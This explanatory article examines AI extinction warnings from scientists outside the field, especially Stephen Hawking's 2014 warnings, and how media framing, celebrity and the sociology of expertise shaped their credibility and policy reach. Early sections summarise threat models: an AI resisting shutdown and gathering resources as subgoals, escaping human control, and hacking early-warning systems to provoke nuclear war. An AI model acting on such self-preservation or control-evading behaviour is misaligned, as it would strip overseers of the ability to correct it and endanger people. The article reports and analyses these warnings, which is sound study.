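# AI extinction warnings by scientists from other fields: media framing, public effect and credibility

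## Who warns that AI could end humanity, and which of them work outside AI?

Extinction warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) are public statements that AI could kill all humans or cause a permanent loss of human control. They are one kind of claim about existential risk, which is any risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Mathematicians were giving such warnings by the 1950s. The best-known one came from the physicist Stephen Hawking in 2014. Since then, warnings have also come from other physicists, several of the people who invented the methods behind today's AI, and the heads of companies that sell it.

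Few listeners can check the reasoning themselves, so it matters a good deal who is giving the warning. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, examined warnings by prestigious scientists, intellectuals and entrepreneurs between 2014 and 2018. He called their expertise in other fields "undeniable" but wrote that their knowledge of AI "remains questionable". That criticism applies to some of them much more than to others.

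### The warning in brief

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, has warned that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", even if nobody uses it with bad intent (quoted in Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). Neural networks are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of many simple connections.

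Almost any task goes better with more money, electricity and computing power, and a system that someone has switched off cannot finish its task. A capable enough system might therefore gather resources and resist being switched off as subgoals, or steps towards its assigned goal, although nobody asked it to do either. If it also planned, persuaded and hacked better than people do, people might be unable to correct it. The Singularity Institute, a research and campaign group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warned that an AI indifferent to people, without hating them, might take scarce resources they need to survive and use them for something else. It dismissed robot rebellions as science fiction.

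Speakers differ on how the end would come and how likely it is. In Geo News' *Doomsday tech* (2026), a computer science professor imagined AI hacking early warning systems to convince people to start a nuclear war. Hinton has talked about cyberattacks and designed viruses. When the BBC asked him in September 2026 whether the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was above 10%, he replied that 10% was not unreasonable, according to 董's Chinese report *AI真的会毁灭人类吗*. He added that the risk is very hard to estimate because people have never made anything that might be cleverer than they are. In Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano spoke of losing control rather than of deaths, warning of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

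### Three mathematicians

Alan Turing, then teaching mathematics at Manchester, said on BBC radio in 1951 that if a machine could think, it might think better than people do. Even if people kept it subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, he said, they would feel humbled as a species. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote". In another talk from around the same time, he said he expected machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's Victorian novel *Erewhon*. Historians disagree about how much he was joking.

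Scientists were already arguing over whose subject machine thinking was before AI was named as a field in 1956. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson gave a public lecture attacking the idea of thinking machines, and he treated the physicists and mathematicians who held it as intruders on a subject he saw as part of medicine.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that a machine can produce things that nobody put into it. His evidence was a checkers program that scored each possible move by a weighted sum of factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces. It periodically reviewed past games and changed the weights to fit the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours,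 it could beat its programmer, and Wiener concluded that it had escaped the programmer's complete control.

Wiener also warned that a machine that acts faster than its owners can follow may do damage before they know to stop it. A bottle factory set to maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have halted it months earlier. A machine that had learned war from a badly scored war game might lose the country while winning on points. Wiener therefore wrote that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is "the purpose which we really desire". Hinton voices recognisably the same worry today. Wiener declined to forecast when chess programs would reach master level because he was not a chess expert, though friends of his expected it within 10 to 25 years.

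I. J. Good, a statistician who broke German codes with Turing during the Second World War, supplied the idea of runaway improvement. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he reasoned that a good enough machine could design a better one, setting off an "explosion". The result might be "a Utopia or [...] the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem, and he thought it important to give them the aim of serving people. In a better-known 1965 paper, he called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that writers who quote the line often drop that condition.

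Good opened his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a biographical note he wrote for a 1998 award ceremony, which was not read aloud there, he suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He was also less cautious than Wiener about dates, and thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century. *All quotes from Irving John Good's* on organism.earth reproduces that passage.

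These three men were hardly outsiders. Turing laid the foundations of computing, and Good helped to build and run early electronic computers. According to Barrat, IBM later asked Good to assess the Perceptron, an early neural network. People who plainly worked in AI also saw the danger. In 1967 Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the field, saw no prospect of very intelligent machines soon but wrote that "the dangers posed are very serious and the problems very difficult". A 2014 article in The Conversation quoted the passage in reply to Hawking.

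### Today's speakers

The people who now warn that AI could end humanity fall roughly into four groups. One is outside scientists, who made their reputations in fields other than AI. Stephen Hawking was known for his work on black holes. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for work on the force that holds atomic nuclei together. Martin Rees, Britain's former Astronomer Royal, helped set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012.

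AI researchers are people who have done published or technical work on AI systems. They include Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the main developers of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Company heads include Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. 董 recounts that in September 2026 Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis called for slower AI development and more regulatory scrutiny. Company heads see unreleased systems that other speakers do not, and they have a financial stake in what the public thinks of those systems.

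Campaigners work full time or nearly so on persuading others. They include Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Anthony Aguirre, who has run the Future of Life Institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom does not fit neatly into any of the groups, though many of the others took their vocabulary from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

For about a decade, British newspaper readers were more likely to meet the idea that AI could end humanity through a philosopher, an astronomer or a businessman than through someone who built AI systems. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk" and found about 200 between 2007 and 2023. Bostrom appeared from the start, Rees dominated for some time after 2012, Hawking appeared in 2014, and Musk's name became frequent from 2015. Hinton appeared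 only in 2023, when he left Google. AI researchers were not wholly absent before then, since Russell had co-written a newspaper article with Hawking, Wilczek and the cosmologist Max Tegmark in 2014. The search also favours people who use the phrase "existential risk", as Bostrom and Rees did.

A person's group also doesn't determine what they believe. Rees signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Nerlich notes that within a week he said in *The Independent* that AI posed a threat on the scale of a pandemic but "won't herald the death of humanity".

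### Hard cases

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* sorts nearly all its signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". Rees is in the second category, along with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a former president of Estonia and the musician Grimes, but so is Altman, who ran an AI company. Amodei and Hassabis also ran AI companies but are listed as AI Scientists, presumably because of their research. It is less clear why Ray Kurzweil, a computer scientist whose listed job was "Principal Researcher and AI Visionary" at Google, is among the Other Notable Figures.

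Tegmark appears on the list as an AI Scientist. He was known as a cosmologist when he wrote with Hawking in 2014, and he later moved his research at MIT towards machine learning. He also campaigns as president of the Future of Life Institute. A reporter could accurately call him a physicist, an AI researcher or an activist, and each description gives readers a different reason to listen to him.

John Hopfield is the opposite case, since he changed AI without leaving physics. In a 1982 paper he described a network of simple on-off units that stores memories much as a magnetic material settles into stable states. Given a damaged pattern, the network completes it by moving towards the nearest stored one. The paper helped to revive research on neural networks. Hopfield is a physicist by training and outlook, but the field of AI still teaches his network, which makes it hard to class him as an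 outsider.

Hinton is an AI researcher, although he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Hopfield. His first degree was in psychology and his doctorate was in AI, so a reader who knew only about the prize would mistake him for a physicist. Amodei took his doctorate in biophysics, then worked on AI at Baidu, Google and OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, so his degree is a poor guide to what he knows now. Even Russell, who looks like the clearest insider, first studied physics.

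Whether a scientist counts as an outsider depends on how much work they have done on AI and whether they did it before or after the warning, rather than on their degree or prizes. Tegmark was an outside scientist in 2014, but he has since moved into AI work and is hard to describe as one today. Hawking never moved into the field.

### Doing the work and talking about it

People can know a good deal about AI without building it. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, two sociologists at Cardiff, distinguish between contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work well enough to add to it, and interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently with the people who do it. A reviewer in American Scientist described the second as being able to "talk the talk" without being able to "walk the walk".

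The distinction grew partly out of Collins's own experience. From the mid-1990s he spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, and he held technical conversations with them although he was not a physicist. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) describe a heated argument in 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project. Collins maintained that the team did not understand the noise in its 40-metre prototype well enough to build the 4-kilometre machines with confidence. Barish answered that the prototype had already reached the required sensitivity and that the rest was engineering. Collins could argue the point with Barish, but he had taken his case from a disaffected scientist on the project and could not have run the experiment himself.

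Collins and Evans go further and conjecture that, in principle, a person with only interactional expertise could match a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. They admit that this may be wrong, and they tried to disprove it with imitation games, in which a judge asks questions to tell real members of a group from people who know only how the group talks. They expected the hard case to be blind people, who have spent their lives among sighted people and their language, but were surprised to find no limit even there.

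This fluency takes long immersion to acquire, and it becomes outdated once a person loses touch with practitioners. Collins and Evans object to a "lite" use of their term, in which people invoke it to justify contributing to a technical debate without first showing that they have the expertise.

On this scale, Russell, Bengio and Hinton have contributory expertise in AI, and Hopfield has it in at least one part of the field. Altman has spent years in daily contact with researchers and probably has as good a claim to interactional expertise as any non-researcher. Rees could have gained it through the Cambridge centre. The case for Hawking is weaker, because writing an article with Russell involves much less contact than spending years among people who build AI systems. Neither Rees nor Hawking took a test like the imitation game, so these judgements rest on their careers and could be mistaken.

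Contributory expertise does not require formal qualifications. After fallout from Chernobyl contaminated the Cumbrian hills in 1986, local sheep farmers knew things about grazing and rainwater that the government's scientists did not, and the scientists were slow to ask them. By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky's lack of a university degree does not put him outside AI, and his technical work has to be judged on its merits.

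### What the audience sees

Newspaper readers have no such scale. They meet a speaker through a frame, which is what a news report selects and emphasises to define an issue. Nerlich recalls that when Rees and his colleagues opened their centre in Cambridge, some tabloids called it the centre for "Terminator studies". The nickname presented a research project on AI, climate change, nuclear war and biotechnology as a story about killer robots.

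Readers also judge a speaker's source credibility, which is how expert and how trustworthy the speaker seems to them. They may accept that the head of an AI company knows the technology but suspect him of advertising it, while trusting an astronomer who seems to have nothing to sell. Because source credibility is the audience's perception, it may not match what the speaker knows, and a physicist with no record in AI can have a great deal of it.

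## How did Stephen Hawking's warning of 2014 become the best-known one?

Hawking's first well-known warning about AI was *Stephen Hawking*, an article published in The Independent on 1 May 2014, which he wrote with two other physicists, Tegmark and Wilczek, and the AI researcher Russell. The sentence people still quote comes from a BBC interview seven months later, in which Hawking said that AI could end the human race.

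### Four authors and one name

The article took its cue from *Transcendence*, a film then in cinemas in which Johnny Depp played an AI researcher. According to the article, the film made it tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, but doing so could be "our worst mistake in history".

Hawking and his co-authors started with the near future, in which armies might use weapons that choose their own targets. After that, AI might bring the economy both great wealth and great upheaval. Looking further ahead, they knew of no physical law that prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a brain does. They repeated Irving Good's idea that such a machine could keep improving its own design. They wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all".

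Only the claim about physical law is a matter of physics. The other claims concern how fast AI is improving, what it might do and who is working on the danger, and Russell was the author with a record of work on those questions.

Hawking and his co-authors also complained that people were neglecting the issue. If aliens sent word that they would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, people would hardly reply that they would leave the lights on, yet that was more or less how the world was treating AI. They saw little serious research outside a few non-profit institutes, the first of which they named as the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Moss (2014), announcing the article on the website of Cambridge's philosophy faculty, described Hawking, Tegmark and Russell as members of CSER's advisory board. The Independent's notes on the authors listed their posts, prizes and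 books but not this role. The tie affects the warning's credibility in both directions, since three of the four authors were recommending the work of a body they advised, but Hawking also had some contact with people who studied the subject.

The headline named only Hawking and attributed to him the question of whether we are "taking AI seriously enough". The caption under his photograph attributed the same point to him. The line below the headline mentioned "a group of leading scientists", but the article did not name them until the end. Two days later, a news agency report, UPI's *Stephen Hawking* (2014), named all four authors in its text but credited the article's examples to Hawking. Electronic Design did mention the coauthors in its headline, *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger*.

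Specialist outlets shared the credit more evenly. The Kurzweil Library's *Are we taking AI seriously enough?* (2014) named all four directly under its headline, and Cambridge's CSER put Tegmark first and Hawking third in its own notice, *Complacency in the face of AI risk*. Readers of those sites probably knew who Russell was, but a newspaper editor could not assume that the paper's readers did.

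### One answer in a BBC interview

Hawking gave his famous warning in answer to a BBC question about his new communication system. He had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer. Intel had built the new system, and the British company SwiftKey had helped with software that learned how he wrote and suggested the words he might want next. The system used a basic form of AI, and Hawking went on to talk about what AI might become. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* of 2 December 2014 quoted him: "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race."

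Hawking's warning relied on a short version of I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. He said an advanced AI would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate", and people, who change only by slow biological evolution, could not keep up. He gave no date or probability for this.

AI was only one of the topics Hawking discussed with the BBC's technology correspondent, Rory Cellan-Jones. The BBC's page for the full interview, *Stephen Hawking*, lists the threat from AI last, after the new speech system and an adult website. Hawking also discussed terrorists' use of the internet and explained why he had kept his robotic voice, which he called his trademark.

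The BBC kept the word "could" in its headline, so it did not turn a possibility into a forecast. But it dropped the word "full", which distinguished a future machine that could match or surpass people from the AI that was helping Hawking to write. A report by the news agency AFP, Ingham and Mollard (2014), in *Artificial intelligence*, quotes him at greater length. There Hawking first says that the primitive forms of AI "have proved very useful", then begins the famous sentence with "But I think". The BBC paraphrased the praise further down and started its quotation after "I think". Such cuts are routine in journalism, but these made an opinion about a hypothetical technology look more like a verdict on AI in general.

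Other outlets reported the warning more loosely. The Register, a technology news site known for mockery, wrote "true" artificial intelligence instead of "full" in *Hawking* (2014) and announced the "RISE of the MACHINES" in the headline. The article joked that Hawking had given his new voice box a workout by predicting doom once again.

The BBC also quoted someone less gloomy, Rollo Carpenter, the creator of Cleverbot, a chatbot that learns from its past conversations. Carpenter believed that people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time", and he was betting that AI would be a force for good. He also expected full AI within a few decades, and said nobody could know whether it would help people without limit, push them aside or "conceivably" destroy them. He and Hawking were fairly close on what might happen and differed mainly on how hopeful to be. The BBC revised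 the page about four hours later, but the headline and Carpenter's comments had been there from the start.

A reader who posted the story about Hawking's warning on a discussion forum at the time wrote that it was the most-read and most-shared news story on the BBC's website. Others there said they had seen it on the BBC's evening television news, or that the ABC in Australia had reported it. These comments are much weaker evidence than audience figures, but they all suggest that the story was very widely covered for a day or two.

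The May article made a fuller case and was co-written by an AI researcher. The December remark was probably easier to repeat because it was a single sentence from one man and could be quoted without a supporting argument. Hawking also depended on a machine to speak, which few reporters would have missed.

### Replies within the week

Ingham and Mollard reported for AFP on 6 December that experts were divided. Daniela Cerqui, an anthropologist at Lausanne, was glad that someone from the "hard sciences" had spoken out, because she had been "saying the same thing for years". Bostrom agreed with Hawking that machines would eventually overtake people and that the change would carry "significant existential risks", but did not think the threat was immediate.

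Several of the AI researchers objected that full AI was a long way off. Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, did not expect it in his lifetime, and pointed out that robots did badly in noisy, cluttered places where people get by on common sense. This objection put the danger further off but did not rule it out, and Hawking had given no date. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel, addressed the warning more directly. He said that evolution had given people a drive to survive, and that it would be very difficult to build one into a machine. An AI could still protect itself as a subgoal of some other goal, without an inborn drive to survive, but Hawking had not made that argument to the BBC.

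Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI expert and moral philosopher in Paris, called the warning "over the top". He said Hawking had no evidence for a technology that would develop separately from people. The criticism was fair, both of the interview remark and of the May article, which contained reasoning and a few recent examples but no data on machines improving themselves.

The BBC also ended its report with a video by Murray Shanahan, an AI professor at Imperial College London, which it billed as a brief introduction to AI. Imperial's own notice, by Ingram, repeated Hawking's claims and described Shanahan as one of many academics with "a less pessimistic outlook", but it did not quote him or explain why he was less pessimistic.

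The most considered reply was the computer scientist David Dowe's article in The Conversation, which the World Economic Forum republished as *Is Stephen Hawking right to worry about artificial intelligence?* (Dowe, 2014). Dowe credited Solomonoff with giving the warning in 1967, but he shared Hawking's concern, wanted a public discussion soon and was pleased that someone so "high profile, able and credible" had raised the issue.

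He then turned to a danger that does not require superior intelligence. People already hand responsibilities to machines to save time and money, he wrote, and mistakes in those machines can spread. Some blame computer trading for much of the 1987 stock market crash. He imagined a program that transcribes a spoken sentence incorrectly, a second that translates the result badly, and a third machine that treats the garbled text as an instruction. If the systems were fast and small enough, people might find it hard to repair them or even turn them off. This example was consistent with Hawking's warning, and readers could picture it without the help of a film. Even so, an article that gave the credit to an AI pioneer had Hawking's name in its title.

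### A quotation without a date

Writers kept using Hawking's BBC line about the end of the human race. In August 2015 The Sunday Times covered an open letter, signed by Hawking and more than 1,000 scientists, that called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. As Nerlich recounts, the paper added the line to its story, although a weapon that people build and aim is a different danger from a machine that redesigns itself.

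Hawking's later statements were more mixed. In a speech covered in Factor's *Stephen Hawking*, he said that powerful AI would be "either the best or the worst thing" ever to happen to humanity, and that he was "very glad that someone was listening" to the 2014 call for more research. In 2017 he told Wired that someone would design an AI that "improves and replicates itself", which he regarded as a new form of life. The World Economic Forum (2017) reported this alongside similar fears from Elon Musk and Bill Gates, and added that quite a few experts considered such warnings fear-mongering.

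The same year, he told the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, that AI could be "the worst event in the history of our civilization" unless people learned to prepare for the risks and avoid them. The dangers he named in the passage CNBC reported were autonomous weapons, new ways for the few to oppress the many, and disruption to the economy. People would help cause all of them, and none amounts to extinction. In another remark, which Nerlich found in 2017 coverage, Hawking said the real risk "isn't malice but competence", because a very able system with goals unlike ours would cause trouble. This remark explains much better than the BBC sentence how the disaster might happen.

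Some of Carpenter's optimism was also attributed to Hawking. In its article *Stephen Hawking*, Computerworld ran a headline in which he expected AI to leave humanity either "infinitely helped" or destroyed, which is nearly what Carpenter had told the BBC in 2014.

Hawking died in March 2018. On 1 May 2023 the New York Post ran a story saying that he had warned that AI could mean the end of the human race. Fact-checkers at Snopes (2023) rated the quotation as correctly attributed and traced it to the BBC interview of 2014. Technology leaders had published an open letter about AI in March 2023, and Hinton's departure from Google became news the same week as the Post's story. A reader could easily have taken Hawking's sentence for a comment on ChatGPT, which OpenAI released more than four years after his death.

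LADbible's *Stephen Hawking shared final warning for humanity shortly before he died* used the same 2014 quotation. Hawking gave that warning more than three years before his death, and he gave several others in between.

### Galanos and the expanding expert

In a 2019 study, the sociologist Vassilis Galanos calls Hawking and similar commentators "expanding experts", prestigious people whose authority in one field stretches to cover AI. Skeptic magazine has made a related complaint about "expert-creep", using Hawking as its example while admitting that singling him out was unfair.

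Galanos took his theory from the sociology of expertise, the field in which Collins and Evans work. For evidence, he compiled a chronology, following these commentators' statements through the press and then looking for traces of them in government documents. This is a reasonable way to find out how a story built up, but a researcher who selects commentators for their prestige will find prestigious commentators, and the method does not measure their share of the whole debate.

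Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed the Independent article, and then Musk added his own warnings. In October 2014 Musk said that if he had to guess at humanity's biggest existential threat, it was probably AI. He also told an audience at MIT that with AI "we are summoning the demon". The BBC mentioned Musk's warning in its Hawking report. The magazine Dazed went further, writing that Hawking was "not the only expert" urging caution and naming Musk, the head of a car company and a rocket company, as the other expert.

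In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter on AI research. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) describes the signatories as "a long list of recognized experts in AI". They called research on making AI systems robust and beneficial important and timely, a much milder claim than Hawking's and one that people could sign without expecting a catastrophe. Musk then gave the institute $10 million for such research. According to the same paper, some people saw the gift as an attempt to head off public hostility to AI before it hurt business.

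Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, was more careful than Musk. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017) quotes him as being "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He expected that machines would first take over many jobs without being superintelligent, which would be good if people managed it well, and would become a concern a few decades later. He still said he agreed with Musk and could not understand why some people were unconcerned.

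By 2017 Musk was urging government to learn as much as possible about AI. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, replied that policymakers should certainly pay attention to AI, but that the existential threat was "doubly distracting". According to The Week's *Stephen Hawking*, Calo thought it distracted them from both AI's potential for good and the harm it was already doing.

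Galanos's main complaint is that AI experts were missing from these debates. He returned to it in his doctoral thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos 2023), for which he interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, most of them between 2017 and 2019. They told him that hype could hurt their research, because people might expect or fear more than researchers could deliver. Many also admitted exaggerating a little when they needed funding.

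### Did the warnings shape policy?

Galanos says that Hawking and other commentators influenced policy. His 2019 study traces their impact on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States, and his thesis adds that 2016 proposals for regulating AI and robots often cited Hawking by name. In a 2019 talk, *AI hype and experts*, he promised to show how Hawking, Musk and others had "affected policy". In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, he again credited them with influencing the policy debate between 2014 and 2018, despite "little to no AI programming knowledge". He recommended that governments bring AI experts into policymaking.

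A citation proves that an official had heard of Hawking. To show that Hawking changed the policy, one would want something more, such as a draft that altered after his remarks or an official who gave them as a reason. Governments had plenty of other prompts in those years. Galanos himself describes how policymakers used a study by the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, in circulation since 2013, with alarming tables of the jobs that computers might take. He also describes the excitement when the program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go. A chronology cannot separate Hawking's effect from theirs. (Effects on the public are a different matter, and researchers have looked for those in Twitter messages from the same period.)

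At least one official body considered the warnings and set them aside. In 2018 the House of Lords committee on AI reported that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". The committee said it had discussed superintelligent machines but believed the real risks to be "far more mundane, yet still pressing". The next day *Artificial Intelligence?*, a reply from the British think tank The Entrepreneurs Network, objected that the Lords might be missing the existential risk, and named Hawking, Musk and Gates as people who took it seriously.

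Galanos's thesis also gives reason to doubt that Hawking strongly influenced governments. It concludes that they had come to treat AI as a narrow technical field with "little or nothing to do with" the old ambition of replicating intelligence, whereas Hawking's warning was entirely about machines that match or exceed human intelligence. It is more plausible that he helped to put AI on the agenda without persuading officials of his view. Galanos allows for something like this when he applies a finding from marketing research that bad publicity can raise sales of a little-known product by making more people aware of it.

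The complaint that AI experts were missing is also partly overstated. Russell co-wrote the first article with Hawking, AI researchers signed the January 2015 letter in large numbers, and AFP found AI specialists in Paris, Montpellier, London and Leeds to comment within four days of the BBC interview. Galanos acknowledges Russell's role and remarks in a footnote that the article's title carried Hawking's name. In 2014 and 2015, AI researchers usually appeared below the headline, as co-authors, signatories or respondents. The Entrepreneurs Network, in its response to the Lords, named Hawking and Musk first and then mentioned that a dozen AI experts had "also signed".

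Galanos's claim about official documents is better supported, since he found few signs of AI practitioners in them in 2016. Some practitioners may have stayed away by choice. In 2018 the former US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger wrote in The Atlantic that human society was unprepared for AI, and Yann LeCun, one of the main developers of neural networks for recognising images, offered an explanation of why such warnings were left to people like Kissinger. He wrote that serious scientists avoided speculating about the future to protect their credibility, and he saw nothing wrong with that.

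## Why do reporters quote famous scientists on subjects outside their field?

If serious scientists avoided speculating about the future, as LeCun said, reporters who wanted such speculation had to ask somebody else. A famous scientist suits them because readers know the name, the title suggests good judgement, and someone who has given hundreds of interviews can usually give a clear quote. Once newspapers print the quote, the scientist becomes better known and more closely associated with the subject, so the next reporter is more likely to ask. Good evidence supports several of these steps, but nearly all of it comes from subjects other than AI.

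### The scientists reporters already know

Research on such people goes back to Rae Goodell's book *The Visible Scientists* (1977), which grew out of her doctoral dissertation at Stanford. *Standing in the limelight* (Physics Today, 1975) reports that she asked a panel of 24 people, mostly science writers, which scientists were most visible to the public. Their answers gave her a list of 39 scientists. She also conducted 95 interviews. The biologist Barry Commoner came first with 19 mentions, while the chemist Linus Pauling and the anthropologist Margaret Mead had 10 each.

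Goodell described these scientists as "knowledgeable, articulate, dramatic, persistent and sophisticated about press operations". Most had a solid scientific reputation before they entered public life. They talked mainly about science-related policy and spoke for themselves rather than for their colleagues. Five panel members named William Shockley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and was by then notorious for his claims about race and intelligence.

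Rödder, Guenther and Joubert's *They never appear on TV* lists being controversial and colourful among the characteristics in Goodell's book. Controversy may matter less than that suggests, since research described in UW-Madison's *Study addresses how scientists interact with the media* challenges the belief that journalists tend to seek out mavericks. Goodell also started with people who already had the press's attention, and most of her panel were the sort of writers who had covered them. She had no comparison group of articulate, dramatic scientists whom nobody interviewed, so she could not tell which traits had attracted the press.

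She thought a small group of scientists could distort the issues by dominating the news. She proposed that more scientists speak up, and that each make clear whether they were speaking as a scientific authority or as a concerned citizen. The BBC's famous quotation from Hawking had no such label.

Shepherd (1981), in *Selectivity of Sources*, examined whether the people the press presented as scientific authorities on marijuana were experts on it. He collected 275 stories about marijuana from three large American newspapers and 26 magazines, then counted how often other scientists had cited the authorities in them. Of these authorities, 69% had no citations for any work on marijuana. The median was 0.2 citations for marijuana research, against 38.9 for research on all subjects. Most had some scientific standing, but they had earned it through work on other subjects.

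Reporters paid some attention to quality, since the studies they covered had about five times as many citations a year as the ones they ignored. But 77% of the stories cited no particular study and relied on what an authority said. Shepherd blamed "science celebrities", and he did find Nobel laureates and world-famous anthropologists giving their opinions on the drug. Yet seven of the ten most quoted authorities were administrators, mainly at government health agencies. His figures are therefore strong evidence that reporters chose people with impressive positions over people who had done the research, and weaker evidence that they chose people for their fame.

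### Hawking as a celebrity scientist

In *The Celebrity Scientists*, communication researcher Declan Fahy (2010) examined media portrayals of four British scientists who wrote popular books: Hawking, Richard Dawkins, Susan Greenfield and James Lovelock. He found that their authority came from their scientific credentials and their public appeal largely from their books. They also spoke "on behalf of science" in general, which helps to explain why reporters did not confine them to one branch of it. Hawking's persona was the "disembodied genius", which has no obvious specialism, so a question about AI would not seem out of place.

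Fahy later extended the work to eight scientists in a book, *The New Celebrity Scientists*. According to *The rise of the new celebrity scientists* (2015), a notice from his university, the book discusses the criticism that some of these scientists speak beyond their expertise and for personal gain.

When Hawking turned seventy in 2012, Fahy argued in Columbia Journalism Review that journalists had covered the celebrations without admitting how much they had done to make Hawking a celebrity. He contrasted Hawking's fame with a 1999 survey in which Physics World asked about 130 physicists to name the five people who had contributed most to physics. Einstein got 119 votes, Richard Feynman 23 and Hawking one. The contrast is a little unfair, because Hawking was being compared with physicists from all of history. Fahy himself called him "no scientific lightweight".

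The journalist Charles Seife, who wrote a biography of Hawking, suggests another reason why reporters listened. In Scientific American's *The Myth of Stephen Hawking*, he argues that good scientists are tentative, which makes them easy to ignore, whereas the public treated Hawking as a prophet. Seife quotes Hawking's close friend Martin Rees, who wrote that Hawking's comments drew "exaggerated attention even on topics where he had no special expertise", such as philosophy and the dangers from aliens and intelligent machines. Rees, an astronomer, was often quoted on the dangers from intelligent machines too.

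### Why the same sentence is news from one person and not another

Journalists often cannot say what makes a story news, so researchers have tried to infer it from what newspapers print. They call the features they find news values. For *What is news?* (2016), Harcup and O'Neill read 711 lead stories from ten British newspapers and recorded which of ten news values each one had. The stories were from November 2014, the month before Hawking spoke to the BBC.

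Bad news was the most common value, in 442 stories, followed by surprise in 345. Two of their categories cover what other researchers call prominence. They found the power elite, meaning powerful people and institutions, in 216 stories. Celebrity, meaning people who are already famous, ranked eighth with 145, so most lead stories evidently did not feature a famous person.

A warning about the distant future is harder to get into the news. Suppose a lecturer unknown outside the field had told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. The remark would count as bad news, and it would have what Harcup and O'Neill call magnitude, since it affects a great many people. But no accident or discovery has occurred, and the lecturer probably thought the same last year, so an editor could reasonably ask why the story should run today.

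When Hawking gives the warning, the news is that he gave it. His name adds celebrity, and his reliance on a computer to speak adds surprise. After this study, Harcup and O'Neill proposed adding several news values to the list, including exclusivity, which covers stories from a news organisation's own interviews, and arresting pictures or sound. The BBC had both. Harcup and O'Neill conclude that a story generally needs at least one news value and preferably more. Hawking's version has about six, compared with two for the lecturer's.

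That count applies their list to a case they did not study. They also looked only at stories editors had printed, not those editors had rejected, so they could not observe how editors chose. To test that directly, a researcher would have to offer editors the same warning under different names.

In August 2015, Hawking made some remarks about black holes in Stockholm. According to Physics Today's *Stephen Hawking's latest physics pronouncements inspire wide attention*, they drew wide coverage just when only "a paltry few" obituaries of Jacob Bekenstein, who had done pioneering work on the physics of black holes, were appearing in the major media. One comparison proves little, but both men were experts in the subject, so differences in expertise can hardly explain the difference in coverage.

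### Halos and the Matthew effect

News values explain why an editor would want the quotation, but not why Hawking's opinion on AI would seem worth having. One possible reason is the halo effect, in which admiration for one of a person's qualities colours judgement of the others. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed 118 students one of two filmed interviews with the same college instructor, who spoke English with a European accent and acted warm in one film and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his looks, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating.

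The experiment shows that an overall impression of a person can change how people judge details they are able to judge separately. It did not test whether brilliance in physics makes someone seem knowledgeable about AI, but that seems likely, especially since most people find an accent much easier to assess than a claim about machine intelligence.

In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton studied how scientists credit one another, using Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates and scientists' diaries, letters and papers. The laureates repeatedly told Zuckerman that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable work. Merton named the pattern after a verse in Matthew's Gospel about giving more to those who have. It appeared mainly when scientists of unequal fame wrote a paper together or made the same discovery separately.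 One chemist said that people who saw his name on a paper were apt "not to remember the other names". Much the same happened to Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek when they wrote an article with Hawking.

Merton thought the attention given to eminent scientists was partly justified. They tend to choose important problems and hold back papers they consider weak, so colleagues with too much to read have a sensible reason to start with the names they know. That reason largely disappears outside the scientist's own field, where the scientist has no record of good work but the name is just as familiar.

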